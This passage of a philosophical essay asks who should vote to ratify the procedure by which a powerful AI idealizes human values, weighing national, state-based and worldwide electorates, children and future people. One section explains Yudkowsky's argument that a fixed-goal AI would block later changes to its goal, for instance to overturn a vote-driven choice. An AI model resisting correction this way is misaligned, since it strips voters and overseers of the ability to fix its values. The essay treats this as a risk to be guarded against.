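Both electorates have endorsed themselves, so the organisers cannot use self-endorsement to choose between them. The world's higher percentage doesn't settle the matter, because under that rule a company board of seven could vote 7–0 to decide alone and beat both. The organisers also can't rely on 800 people outnumbering 24, because counting everyone's opinion equally already treats the whole world as the electorate.

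A vote like this can still count against an electorate. If 24 of the 40 had preferred a world vote, nobody could have defended the national electorate by appealing to its own wishes. But an electorate's approval of itself is weak evidence that it is the right one, and that approval may not last. Swiss men refused women the federal vote by about two to one in 1959 and granted it by about the same margin in 1971.

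To discount self-serving answers, Yudkowsky would let anyone advise an AI's programmers about whose wishes it should follow, but would delete the adviser's own name from the advice before looking at it. If the same test were applied to the choice of voters, someone who thinks "my country should decide" would have to defend a general rule, such as "whichever country builds the AI should decide". Many of the 24 might drop that rule if a rival country were about to build the AI first. Others might sincerely accept it, so the test does not prove that the world is the right electorate. But it shifts the dispute from what each group wants for itself to which general rule is better, and people can argue about that without first holding a vote.

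### Arrhenius: letting the ideal choose the voters

The regress begins only if voters must be chosen by a vote, and Arrhenius denies that they must. He relies on his distinction between democracy as an ideal, which he takes to be a fair distribution of power, and democracy as a decision method, such as a referendum with a particular electoral roll. Without holding a vote, we can compare methods by asking how well each would serve the ideal in the circumstances, and we can test the ideal by asking whether it fits our considered judgements about power and democracy.

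Dahl and Whelan objected that the all-affected principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius agrees that nobody could run a country that way, but thinks we can still use the principle to judge which of the electorates we could actually assemble is better. He compares it to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise well-being. Someone who tried to calculate the effects of every act would often get them wrong, and might do better to routinely keep promises and obey the law. That is an objection to utilitarianism as an everyday method but not as an ideal, since we can still use it in a "cool hour" to judge whether those routines are good.

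For example, Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant on its south coast, within 40 kilometres of all of Copenhagen. Swedish voters controlled the decision through their parliament, while the Danes, who might have borne most of the harm from a serious accident, had hardly any say. Arrhenius can criticise that arrangement for leaving out people with a great deal at stake, without knowing whether Swedes or Danes would have voted to include the Danes.

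The same reasoning decides between the two self-endorsing electorates. If a fair distribution of power gives influence to the people a decision affects, and the AI will affect everyone, then the world electorate is better than the national one, whatever percentage of its own vote each received. I think this is the right kind of answer because it gives a reason that people outside the winning group can assess.

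It still leaves the organisers much to decide. Arrhenius says that real procedures should approximate the ideal, but, as Lagerspetz objected, the all-affected principle provides no way to measure how close a procedure comes. Somebody also has to decide, without a prior vote, how the ideal applies to particular people, including whether prisoners may vote and which documents prove a person's age. Arrhenius treats the democratic ideal as one consideration among several. If a developer argues that a world vote would take too long, the ideal gives a reason to hold it anyway, but Arrhenius leaves aside how to weigh that reason against the harm from delay.

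### Three versions of the problem

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think theorists often confuse three claims about what makes a decision democratic. The procedural claim is that voters must have adopted the rules democratically, including the rule about who votes. The conceptual claim is that the meaning of the word "democracy" must determine who votes. The value-focused claim is that whatever makes democracy worth having must determine who votes.

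Only the procedural claim produces the regress. If every democratic decision needs an earlier democratic decision behind it, then no decision has ever been democratic, because nobody can complete an infinite series of votes. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson reject this requirement, noting that standard definitions of democracy do not include it. In their counterexample, a monarch who is about to lose power decrees that everyone will have a fair and equal chance to argue about a matter and vote on it. The people deliberate and decide unanimously. No vote authorised the decree, and the people might even have rejected it if asked, yet their decision still seems democratic. They add that a monarch's decisions do not stop being monarchical because the people once voted to have a monarchy. In both cases, how a form of rule began does not determine whether it is democratic or monarchical now.

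Their remaining argument is that we have a duty to make some collective decisions democratically, and we could not have that duty if doing so were impossible. A determined defender of the regress could reply that it is impossible, so we have no such duty. They admit that this defender might accuse them of begging the question, but note that many theorists who take the regress seriously also believe in the duty, and so must give up at least one of their views.

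The monarch example is relevant to a ratification vote because the developer is also unelected. If a developer gave all adults an equal vote and adopted the procedure they chose, the vote would not be undemocratic merely because the developer had no mandate to draw up the roll. But the example is convincing partly because the monarch gives everyone a vote. If he had included only his relatives, few of us would call the result democratic. The example therefore shows that a roll drawn up undemocratically can be acceptable, but not which rolls are.

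Dahl thought the meaning of "democracy" rules out at least some electorates. If any group could count as the people, he argued, the Soviet Union would have been a democracy if its Politburo had been internally democratic and had ruled everyone else. Goodin goes further and regards the all-affected principle as itself democratic, because it counts everyone's interests equally. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson doubt that the word's meaning settles this much. The all-subjected principle also gives people equal power, and some theorists want votes in proportion to stakes without seeming to misunderstand the word. But Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson don't think the meaning has to settle who may vote. In their view, if the electorate fits the value that makes us care about democracy, nobody can object to it on democratic grounds.

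They show how this works for three accounts of why democracy is valuable. If democracy matters because it lets people influence decisions that affect them, the voters should be the people the decision affects. The philosopher Niko Kolodny values democracy as part of a society in which people relate to each other as equals. On his account, people who are socially related should decide together, but humans need not share a vote with Martians who never interact with them. On a third account, in the spirit of Schumpeter, democracy is valuable because it replaces one governing elite with another, so the right electorate is whichever one keeps that turnover going.

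The account based on influence gives nearly every adult a vote on how an AI should idealize human values. Kolodny's account probably does too, since trade, migration and the internet already connect most people, and a single AI acting for all of them would connect them further. The Schumpeterian account gives little guidance, because a single vote on a procedure does not replace a governing elite. People who disagree about why democracy is valuable may therefore still agree on a worldwide electorate. However, someone who values democracy only as a means to welfare might endorse excluding a hated minority if that would make a large majority much happier. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson reply that the fault then lies in caring about democracy only for its effects on welfare. I think they are right, but the choice of voters then depends on rejecting some moral views that participants in the ratification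 may hold.

### Founders who admit new voters

Organisers who can't agree on an electorate might start with a small one and let it admit others. Clubs and learned societies grow this way. *Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) models the process as a game with a fixed number of periods. A group of founders holds an election at the start of each period, and a candidate needs only one member's vote to get in. New members vote from the next election onwards, and nobody leaves. In the simplest version, a member gains one point for each period spent with a friend and loses slightly more than one for each period spent with an enemy.

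Members in this model sometimes delay admitting their friends. Suppose a society will last three periods and has one founder, Ana. Her friend Ben would bring in two people she dislikes. If she admits him in the first period, she gains a point in that period, but his two friends join in the second and she loses about a point in each of the last two periods, for a total of about −1. If she waits until the third period, Ben never gets to vote and she finishes with +1. Barberà and colleagues also show that a member may vote for an enemy. This is surprising because one vote is enough to admit anyone, so nobody needs an enemy's help to bring in a friend.

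The model shows why a founding electorate may be slow to expand even if its members have nothing against outsiders. Suppose the citizens of the developer's country mostly favour procedure A and expect foreign voters to favour procedure B. They might sincerely welcome the foreigners as fellow voters and still put off admitting them until A has won. The model does not solve the boundary problem, however, because it takes its founders as given. A real electorate is also unlikely to let one member admit whomever she likes.

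### Yudkowsky and Baum on where to begin

Some writers on AI have faced a similar problem in choosing the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky would start with living humans and let their idealized wishes decide whether to admit anyone else. Because he wanted the programmers to settle as little as possible permanently, he thought the starting arrangement should not contain irreversible steps. A rule requiring compromise for every change is an example, because abolishing the rule would also require a compromise, which people may never reach.

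He also saw that a procedure cannot choose its own starting point. You cannot ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier, because you would already need to know what the word means. But you can ask how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then ask what those wiser people would say. Each round depends on the one before, and the first depends on something the programmers chose.

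Seth Baum (not Steingrüber's co-author) gives that first choice much more weight in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He calls it the choice of standing, meaning whose values the designers count, and argues that they must make it first because any later decision about standing will depend on it. In a democracy, he writes, this is "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". For example, women in the United States and other countries first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Designers who avoid the issue settle it by default. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, which in effect gave standing to whoever wrote most, and they soon taught it to produce obscenities.

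Baum and Yudkowsky agree that somebody has to choose the first group, but they disagree about how far that group can be trusted to admit everyone who ought to belong. Women's suffrage gives each of them some support, because men did eventually extend the vote, as Yudkowsky would hope, but women had to wait for men to agree. Baum's example of posthumans, people so changed by technology that they are no longer quite human, is harder for Yudkowsky to answer. If the first group consists only of humans and prefers that humans stay as they are, an AI acting on the group's wishes may prevent posthumans from ever existing, and then none could ask to join.

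A founding group can also expel some of its members. Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of humanity, even after idealization, might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to ensure that the 20% grew up to share the majority's selfishness. He did not want to forbid this in advance, because programmers who keep adding rules until the result looks right are choosing the result themselves. His safeguard was that someone could still switch the AI off before it began to act. If the 80% remade the 20%, a later vote to reverse this would probably fail, because the people who might have voted for it would no longer want to.

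### Whether a later vote can correct the first

Political history gives some reason to start with an imperfect electorate. In the summer of 2026, Landemore proposed in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. She concedes that the participants might not represent humanity, but argues that every constitutional tradition now regarded as legitimate began with an exclusion at least as serious. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected them without declaring them void.

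Landemore's plan includes opportunities for correction. An online deliberation among people around the world would test the first draft and could replace parts of it. Local and national citizens' assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and then a global assembly that could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier work. If AI advances too fast for the later stages, the world will at least have the first draft. She compares it with what she sees as the present situation, in which a few companies and governments decide for everybody. By that standard, even a badly skewed consultation may be an improvement.

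Excluded people could correct earlier constitutions partly because they were still there to object. Women could march, publish, refuse to pay taxes and persuade the men they lived with, and legislators could amend the law once they yielded to the pressure. Landemore's draft would leave similar room for protest, since she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. A ratified idealization procedure would leave less room for protest if a very powerful AI began to act on it at once.

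Yudkowsky described the main danger in 2004. A machine that maximises a fixed goal will not let anyone alter that goal, because the altered machine would do worse by the standard of the current one. Suppose an AI adopts the goal of dividing the coast into private plots after a vote that left out the forty fishers. If the organisers later let the fishers vote and a new majority chooses the commons, the AI has a reason to prevent the change to its goal, since fewer plots would exist afterwards. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this by designing a goal that people could still correct as the machine rewrote itself, but he regarded that as an unsolved technical problem.

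This argument is about one kind of machine and doesn't show that every powerful AI would behave this way. Developers revise the values they set for present models. Landemore mentions that Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, though she objects that a small internal team wrote it. But the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If people hold out for a wider electorate when they could have corrected the AI later, they lose time, which may itself be serious if a less careful developer is close behind. If they go ahead with a narrower one and can't correct the AI later, the people left out of the first vote will have lost their only chance to take part.

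Even an AI that accepted correction could make some exclusions permanent. Suppose it divides the coast into private plots and the fishers win a vote thirty years later. They can take down the fences, but many of those who knew how to run the commons will have died, and their children may have grown up preferring the plots. The first decision would have shaped the people who voted later.

A narrow founding electorate is therefore much easier to defend if it approves only a draft, or an AI limited to actions that a wider electorate could undo, than if it launches the AI for good. Yudkowsky expected that the programmers would at some point make their last decision and start the AI irrevocably. Any wider electorate meant to correct the first one would have to vote before then.

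## Living people: citizens of the developers' countries, or everyone

If a wider electorate has to vote before the AI starts work, the organisers must decide how wide to make it. The obvious candidates among living people are the people building the AI, the citizens of the country where they build it, the world's people voting through their states, and the world's people voting directly.

| Electorate | People it covers | Share of the world's 8.3 billion people |
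|---|---|---|
| The people building the AI | Perhaps 10,000 for a large developer | About 0.0001% |
| Citizens of the country where they build it | About 350 million in the United States, or 1.4 billion in China | About 4%, or 17% |
| Everyone, through their states | Nearly 8.3 billion, though governments may cast the votes | Nearly 100% |
| Everyone, directly | The same people, of whom about 5.9 billion are adults | Nearly 100%, or 71% counting adults only |

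The figures are rounded, and those for the United States and China include children, so the number of citizens old enough to vote is smaller. Even a joint American and Chinese electorate, which would be an enormous diplomatic achievement, would leave out almost four in five of the world's people.

### The people building the AI

The builders' unmatched knowledge of how procedures A and B would run, and their ability to hold a vote in an afternoon, have little bearing on whose values the AI should serve. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. He separates "shareholders", such as developers and companies, from "stakeholders", the people a system affects. A system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly while serving one group at another's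 expense. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected by the software have the least access to ways of correcting it. A vote by the builders for procedure A would therefore show that A suits them, but not that it suits the other people the AI affects.

Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who have no prior claim to a larger vote than anybody else. The Arbital entry on CEV treats the point more carefully, because two of its reasons for leaving mammals out of the extrapolation base would also leave out everyone except the project's contributors. The first is that if the contributors ought to include other people, their own idealized wishes will be to include them. The second is that the contributors can care about other people's welfare without taking those people's values as an input, and those values might contain something horrible.

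Arbital avoids this conclusion by giving a third reason for including everyone. Other humans, unlike non-human mammals, can sponsor the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry at a few people who seem to be taking over the world. The entry's case therefore depends partly on what people could do if the contributors left them out.

### What a national vote has going for it

A national electorate's biggest advantage is that its government can enforce its decision. If American voters choose B, Congress can write B into law and a court can order the developer to comply. The developer could ignore a global vote for B. Song argues more generally that people who agree about what rights they have may still violate those rights unless a common authority steps in, and that the modern state is the main authority able to do so.

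Somebody would also have to check that the developer had actually built procedure B. A legislature can summon the developer's engineers, and voters can replace legislators who fail to do so. A worldwide electorate assembled for one ballot would dissolve after the count, leaving nobody responsible for checking.

Song also thinks lasting state institutions help to build trust, which she defines, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, as putting something you value at risk of other people's malfeasance, mistakes or failures. She expects voters to know less about transnational issues than about their own country's, and she points out that money is distributed even more unequally between states than within many of them. Rich voters could therefore dominate a worldwide campaign more thoroughly than a national one.

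Much of this supports giving a state a role, though, which doesn't require excluding foreigners from the vote. Congress could pass a law binding the developer to the result of a worldwide vote, much as courts enforce arbitration awards made abroad, and its committees could then check what the developer built. Trust is harder to create by law. But a purely American vote would put at risk things that Kenyans and Indonesians value, which is what trust involves in Tilly's sense, without their having agreed to trust anyone.

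Song also worries about the size of a world electorate. She quotes Robert Dahl's remark that an association including everyone affected might be too huge for even "a faint approximation to equal participation". If every adult spoke for one minute, a town of 10,000 could finish in a week, but the United States would take about 500 years and the world about 11,000. Both of the larger electorates would need representatives, the press and organised campaigns, so the question is whether those can work across the world as they do across a large country.

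The statistical evidence on country size and democracy is mixed. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, who thinks global democracy unlikely but possible, relies partly on a study by Andrew Rose. Rose found that larger countries score somewhat better on two common measures of democracy and political rights, and slightly but not significantly worse on a third. Song replies that one of those measures, the Polity index, takes almost no account of who may vote. It rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in federal elections, so it is a poor guide to choosing an electorate. The largest countries in such data have about 1.4 billion people, so applying the trend to all humankind means extending it to a population nearly six times that of any country observed.

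In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin suspects that people often defend existing electorates out of self-interest. Before Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* expected people who gained the vote to help others gain it. But once middle-class voters had it, most wanted to conserve the institutions they used to attack, because each new voter would dilute their own votes. Citizens of a country that is ahead in AI have the same incentive, and much more to lose by sharing the vote. This is a reason to check whether people apply Song's arguments consistently, for instance by also accepting a purely Chinese electorate for an AI built in China. It doesn't refute those arguments, which would be just as good or bad if nobody profited from them.

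### Fallout over Mexico

Arrhenius imagines a referendum in which American voters choose a nuclear test site near the border that sends fallout into Mexico. This electorate could meet all of Song's requirements. The voters might trust each other, their representatives might answer to them, and the courts might work perfectly. Arrhenius points out that if existing territory settles who votes, the border site is even the more democratic choice, because most Americans want it and Mexican opinion should not count. Song would prefer treaties that limit what states do to each other. But a treaty protects Mexicans only if the American government signs it, and American voters choose that government.

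Arrhenius also suggests a way to distinguish exclusion from having a very small say. A person has some influence over a choice between two options if there is at least one possible pattern of other people's preferences under which hers would decide the result. No such pattern exists for the Mexicans. A voter in a worldwide ballot has almost no chance of casting the deciding vote, but her vote would be decisive under some patterns. Song objects that a global electorate dilutes each person's voice, but this compares a citizen's small say with a smaller one. Most people are not citizens of the developers' countries, and a worldwide ballot would give them a tiny say where they would otherwise have none.

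Letting Mexicans vote might not save them, however. Mexico has about 130 million people and the United States about 350 million, so if everyone voted to spare their own country, the border site would still win. To reach half of the combined 480 million, the Mexicans would need 110 million Americans to vote with them, nearly a third of the country. So besides excluding Mexicans, the referendum is also at fault for offering an option that no majority should be able to choose.

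*Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017), an article in *The Review of Politics*, would make the second fault the main one. It treats our judgements about basic moral prohibitions as firmer than any theory that might explain them. For example, we rule out racist political institutions without first working out whether they count as democratic. By the same reasoning, we can condemn dropping fallout on Mexicans without a theory of who belongs in the electorate.

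This works for the fallout because almost everyone agrees that poisoning the neighbours is wrong. It works much less well for A and B. Suppose American voters ratify A, and the AI then divides a common fishing ground in the Philippines into private plots. Plenty of decent people favour private plots, so the fishers can't say that A has broken a rule everyone already accepts. The fishers' main complaint is that nobody asked them. Exclusion therefore matters more in a ratification vote than in Arrhenius's example, though the harm in his example is far worse.

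Some decisions about AI affect fewer people. Arrhenius notes that the school board's curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, but the hair spray Waco's teachers use is their business if it destroys the ozone layer. A vote on the values of an AI tutor in American classrooms seems similarly local, while a vote on the values of an AI that acts everywhere seems to concern people everywhere.

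National votes could also contradict each other. Suppose Americans ratify method A for an AI built in California, the Chinese ratify method B for one built in Beijing, and both AIs are meant to act worldwide. Each vote may have been fair by that country's own standards, but neither gives the other country's developer a reason to stop.

### Everyone, but through their states

States could do the voting. Each would ask its own people, and the states would then adopt a procedure by treaty. This would reach nearly everybody through registers, courts and polling stations that already exist. It would also give the result some legal force, since each government could require the developers on its territory to follow the procedure.

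The result might not match what the world's people want, though. Suppose the world has three states. In each of the first two, 60 people vote for procedure A and 40 for procedure B. In the third, 100 vote for A and 700 for B. A wins by two to one if each state has one vote, but B wins by 780 to 220 if the organisers count individual votes. Giving larger states more votes would reduce the problem, but how to weight the votes is a separate dispute.

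A state may also vote without asking its citizens. If its government doesn't hold free elections, the state's vote may tell us little about what its citizens want. Stateless people would have no state to vote through. A minority spread across several countries, such as the Kurds, couldn't combine its votes, although a procedure that idealizes people as members of communities might well treat it as one community.

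Another arrangement is Goodin's higher tier of government, which would handle only matters that lower tiers can't or won't manage effectively. Everyone affected, whatever their country, would elect its representatives, and some matters would be off limits to every tier. Goodin treats who votes as a separate question from whether a matter should go to a vote at all, and he leaves the second question to other principles. With a powerful AI, the higher tier might decide how to prevent runaway machines and leave decisions about fishing grounds to the people who live beside them.

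Dividing decisions between local and higher tiers is sensible for ordinary laws, but an idealization procedure determines what the AI takes people to want on every subject, including how much coastal towns should decide for themselves. If the higher tier ratifies procedure A and a coastal town would have chosen B, the town keeps its power over the fishing grounds only if applying A happens to support that. To protect local power, the ballot would have to reserve some matters for local decision before anyone voted.

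### A line on which rivals could agree

The arguments so far concern what people are entitled to, but Arbital's case for including all living people relies more on keeping the peace. According to Arbital, "the people who are still alive", each counted equally, is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it too.

Its argument starts with two people, Alice and Bob, who expect that their idealized wishes would differ. Each would like the AI to follow their own idealized wishes, but needs support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. Alice can't persuade those three that morality requires the AI to follow her, because Bob can say the same about himself. Nor does it help her to argue that her idealized wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are, because if they care about closeness to their own wishes, they would do better with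 an AI that takes everyone's wishes as its input. All five can agree to this before anyone knows the results, and can set up checks now on whoever builds the AI later.

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by imagining a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are able to build such an AI but fear they might get it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, since he would never do it. The best they can offer is advice that he could equally well give them. They can't get him to include only Muslims, so they would tell him to include the whole world, and by the same reasoning they should include the whole world themselves.

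Yudkowsky noticed that this agreement would not end the quarrel. His imaginary terrorists, aware that only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, would next want the AI to extrapolate people far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam. The quarrel would shift from whom to include to how to idealize them. This isn't a defect in a ratification vote, which is meant to settle the second question. He also admitted that he didn't know whether two cautious AI projects would find anything to fight over.

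*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for starting with only certain people's minds, but fully concedes that including everyone is a good Schelling point. It then challenges readers to quickly name the subset they would choose instead. The difficulty of answering suggests that no subset stands out.

All of this concerns the extrapolation base, which is a little different from an electorate. Arbital's boundary is simple because it includes newborns and uncontacted tribes. An electorate can't include newborns, so it needs an age limit, and there is no age that everyone would think of first.

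### Rival lines, and the people who would lose influence

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that equal shares for the living are much of a Schelling point. The same five people might each draw a different line:

- Alice gives equal weight to every living person.
- Bob gives equal weight to every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, gives weight according to people's current influence in the world.
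- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, gives equal weight to every human who has ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, gives weight to the people who would have existed in future generations.

The commenter thought these were a tiny fraction of the plausible lines, and that none was strong enough to silence people who preferred another.

This is a strong objection to Arbital's base, but it is much weaker when applied to voters, because Bob's animals, Dennis's dead and Evelyn's unborn can't fill in a ballot. Unless somebody votes on their behalf, which needs a separate argument, an organiser is left choosing between Alice's line and Carol's. In practice the most likely rival is "our own citizens", which is not on the commenter's list. That line is easy to think of, but each country would mean a different set of citizens by it, so countries can't converge on it.

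Carol's line is the serious one, and the commenter argued for it. If the aim of including everyone is to get people to cooperate instead of fighting over AI, the natural method is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal shares do nearly the opposite, because they take away most of the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the plan needs. The commenter compared this to someone who wakes up as dictator of the world and wants to behave decently. That person could redistribute everything equally or leave everything as it is, and people could reasonably object to either.

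One reply is that a powerful AI will create so much wealth that nobody will need to fight over shares. The commenter accepted this for people who just want to live happy, normal lives. But many people also want the world as a whole to go a certain way, and more wealth doesn't stop those wishes from conflicting.

Losing influence does not by itself give a developer a reason to defect, though the commenter is right that influence matters to the people who have it. Suppose a developer assigns a value of 1 to a world run on its own values and 0 to a disaster. If it races its rivals, it expects a 30% chance of winning, a 50% chance that a rival wins, which it values at 0.4, and a 20% chance of disaster. Racing is then worth 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. If it expects a procedure chosen by all humankind to give a result worth 0.7, it should join the vote. If it expects only 0.4, it should race. Its staff's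 share of the vote is negligible in both cases. The choice depends on how much the developer likes what other people are likely to choose and how dangerous it thinks the race is.

So equal votes could persuade developers to cooperate if they roughly trust humankind or are badly frightened of the race, but not someone with unusual plans for the whole world and a good chance of carrying them out. The organisers would have to offer that person a larger say. But if influence over the AI depends on power at the time of the agreement, every government and company has a reason to gather more power before signing. This could start the kind of race the agreement was meant to prevent, a risk the commenter's argument leaves out.

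Arbital can't easily object to bargaining with the powerful, because its own argument partly does the same. It leaves the dead out of the base because they will not rise from their graves to complain. A rule that includes people because they can complain will tend to favour those who can complain most effectively. The entry avoids this by appealing to decency, including the powerless because ignoring them would be a "jerkish" thing to do. The page later gained further sections in answer to the commenter, one of which would let the project's contributors veto the result, so equal shares for the living were not quite enough to settle the matter even for their defenders.

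### Does the boundary problem call for global democracy?

Some theorists, including two whom Song describes, think the boundary problem requires global institutions regardless of what happens with AI. David Held wanted to start with humanity as a whole and place states under an overarching democratic law. Hans Agné argued that all of humanity should be included in deciding disputes over where one electorate ends and another begins, and he thought this could justify a global authority to settle contested borders.

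The 2017 article accepts that the world needs reform but calls the boundary problem a distraction in thinking about global reform. The needs of poor and oppressed people often give decisive reasons to let them live in the countries they want to enter, and those reasons don't depend on any worry about how to define an electorate. Exclusion is also not always wrong in itself. For example, universities turn away job candidates whose research doesn't fit their priorities, and hardly anyone thinks that this alone makes the decision illegitimate.

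Abizadeh holds that states owe foreigners a say over border controls. The article argues that his premises imply too much. A state with official racial segregation can't justify telling its citizens to obey laws they think unjust by saying that the system treats people as equals. If policing a border without consulting foreigners also denies billions of people their equal standing, then nearly every democracy has the same defect, and its citizens have no general duty to obey the law as such. Most people will find that hard to believe. Abizadeh could accept some of it and say that states have less authority than they claim, but his theory would then be more radical than a proposal about borders.

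The objection to Goodin is more relevant to a vote on idealization. Goodin bases inclusion on people's interests, and in earlier work he allowed that representatives may do what is truly in the people's interests but too hard for the people to do themselves, since voters will judge them in the long run. The article replies that people may consistently vote against their own interests, so it is unclear why someone with Goodin's view should want democracy at all. Value idealization strengthens this objection, because if interests are the only reason to give people votes, and an AI could work out those interests better than any election, the vote looks unnecessary. Goodin needs another reason to hold the vote, such as people's disagreement about which way of working out their interests is correct.

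The article's general advice is sound, since much global reform can go ahead without a theory of who should vote. But whoever organises a ratification vote has to decide who is eligible before holding it. Under the article's approach, they could still defend that decision with a plain moral claim, for instance that nobody should permanently change the conditions of other people's lives without asking them, instead of deriving it from the concept of democracy.

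Song also rejects a world state, which someone who accepts that democracy needs a state might propose as a way to make democracy global. She objects even to a version that leaves armies and most decisions to smaller units, as the political scientist Alexander Wendt has suggested. She cites Kant's fear that a single world power would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy, and Michael Walzer's fear that some cultures can't survive without a degree of separation. She adds that a world state would have the greatest democratic deficit of all, and that a dominant country might use it to make its own force seem legitimate.

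A single ballot is not a world state, because it creates no army and ends when the votes are in. An AI that can enforce one set of idealized wishes everywhere is closer to what Kant feared than any parliament would be, and it might not collapse. But that danger comes from the AI's power, regardless of who ratified it. Shrinking the electorate to one country would leave that power unchanged and take away the only say that other people had. Walzer's worry is likewise a reason to vote for a procedure that leaves room for different cultures, or to limit what the AI may do. Song's point about a dominant country does apply to the vote itself. If the developer's government paid for a worldwide ballot, wrote the questions and counted the votes, foreigners would have good reason to doubt the result, even if all of them could vote.

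### Rolls that an organiser could defend

If an AI will act worldwide, an organiser who accepts the all-affected principle should put every living adult on one electoral roll. If that is impossible, a vote through states comes reasonably close, provided each state consults its people. A purely national roll is hard to defend on this principle unless the AI's effects stay inside the country, as a classroom tutor's might.

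The all-subjected principle gives the same electorate if the AI can force its decisions on people anywhere. Song rejects the principle as the main basis for an electorate, but thinks it would at least entitle everyone under coercion to an equal say in deciding how much of a say they get. On that reading, the organiser could limit foreigners to a voice without a full vote only if they had first had an equal part in agreeing to this.

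An organiser who thinks that voters need shared institutions and trust can defend letting only a country's citizens vote on its national AI. If the AI acts worldwide, the same reasoning supports separate national votes followed by a treaty, rather than letting one country's voters decide for everyone else, since Americans' trust in each other gives them no authority over Mexicans.

If the organiser mainly wants rivals to stop racing, one vote for each living person is the easiest rule to state and check. The organiser should expect to bargain with whoever could still refuse to cooperate, and should say openly which concessions are meant to keep the peace and which are owed as a matter of right. None of these approaches supports limiting the vote to the people building the AI, unless the AI will never affect anyone else. Even if every living adult could vote, about 2.4 billion children would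 be left out.

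## People who cannot vote: children, future generations and other beings

An adult electorate leaves out 2.4 billion children, who have a strong claim to be included because the leading rules of inclusion already admit them. Angell (2019), in *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights*, shows this with Louise, a four-year-old who wants a driving licence and a paid job so that she can buy a car. The law forbids her both. Laws on driving and work affect her interests, so the all-affected principle gives her a vote on them. Almost any other law might affect her too, so the principle also gives her a vote in general elections. The all-subjected principle gives her a vote as well, because the law binds her as it does her parents. Angell expects nearly everyone to find giving Louise a vote unacceptable and counts this against both principles.

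Defenders of the all-subjected principle have looked for exceptions that would exclude children. Some say that small children can't understand what an election is about. Angell allows that a test of competence may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from a principle about who is bound by the law, so it looks like it was added to get the expected answer. Others point out that children have fewer legal duties than adults. But if fewer duties meant a weaker claim to vote, a severely disabled person who owes no income tax would have a weaker claim than an able-bodied worker. The law also applies to small children even though courts don't prosecute them, because it gives them rights.

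Angell's alternative gives a person a vote only if a decision will actually affect life plans she has chosen autonomously, or will prevent her from developing or revising such plans. Louise is too young to weigh her options critically, so she has no autonomous plans that a traffic law could affect. Some ten-year-olds may be mature enough to vote on some subjects, and Angell is willing to let them.

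The second half of that rule could readmit Louise to a ratification vote, because an AI might stop her from growing up to plan her own life, which a traffic law won't do. If procedure B wins, the AI will work out what a fishing community would want if its members reflected together. It might then arrange the town's schools and work so that a fisher's daughter never seriously considers leaving. In that case, a rule meant to exclude four-year-olds would give Louise a claim to vote when she has the most at stake. She can't use a ballot paper, so somebody would have to vote for her, or the organisers would have to limit what the AI may do to her.

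Ordinary elections exclude children only temporarily. A girl who turns 18 the day after an election can vote in the next one. But if the ratification happens only once, a girl who just misses it may live for another sixty years under a procedure she never voted on. The organisers could lower the voting age. Each year they lowered it would add roughly 130 million voters, and a voting age of ten would add about a billion but still leave out 1.3 billion younger children. The usual worry that children aren't competent to vote is weaker here than in an ordinary election, since most adults would find a ballot on idealization procedures difficult too.

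Baum suggests that leaving children out may not matter much if their parents are included, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. But he notes that young people often have different values, for example about gay and transgender people. A parent may therefore care deeply about a child's welfare and still be wrong about what the child will come to value.

### Whether a vote can affect people not yet born

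A child can grow up and demand another vote, but someone born in 2200 can't take part in a vote held today. The all-affected principle therefore seems impossible to satisfy, because political decisions affect future people too. Tännsjö (2007) defends the principle in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* by denying that our political decisions affect people in the distant future at all.

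His reason is that such decisions determine who will exist. A large policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries, nobody living in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. An AI acting worldwide would probably produce the same result much sooner.

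Suppose procedure A wins and the AI divides the coast into private plots. In 2200 Maria lives there, in a poorer town than procedure B would have produced. If B had won, other people would have lived in the richer town and Maria would never have existed. As long as her life is worth living, the vote for A has not made her worse off. It has not harmed the people who would have lived in the richer town either, because they never exist.

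Tännsjö thinks it is a mistake to object that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will share interests such as not living near leaking nuclear waste. He argues that each person who lives near the waste owes her existence to the policy that put it there, so if her life is worth living, she has reason to be glad of that policy. He still thinks leaving the waste would be wrong, but not a wrong done to anyone in particular. In his view, a moral theory has to explain the wrong in some other way, for instance by comparing total well-being in the futures with and without the waste.

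Even if our decision creates people so miserable that they would rather not have lived, he finds it hard to say that we have affected them, because their alternative was no life rather than a better one. Many people will think the argument has gone wrong by this point.

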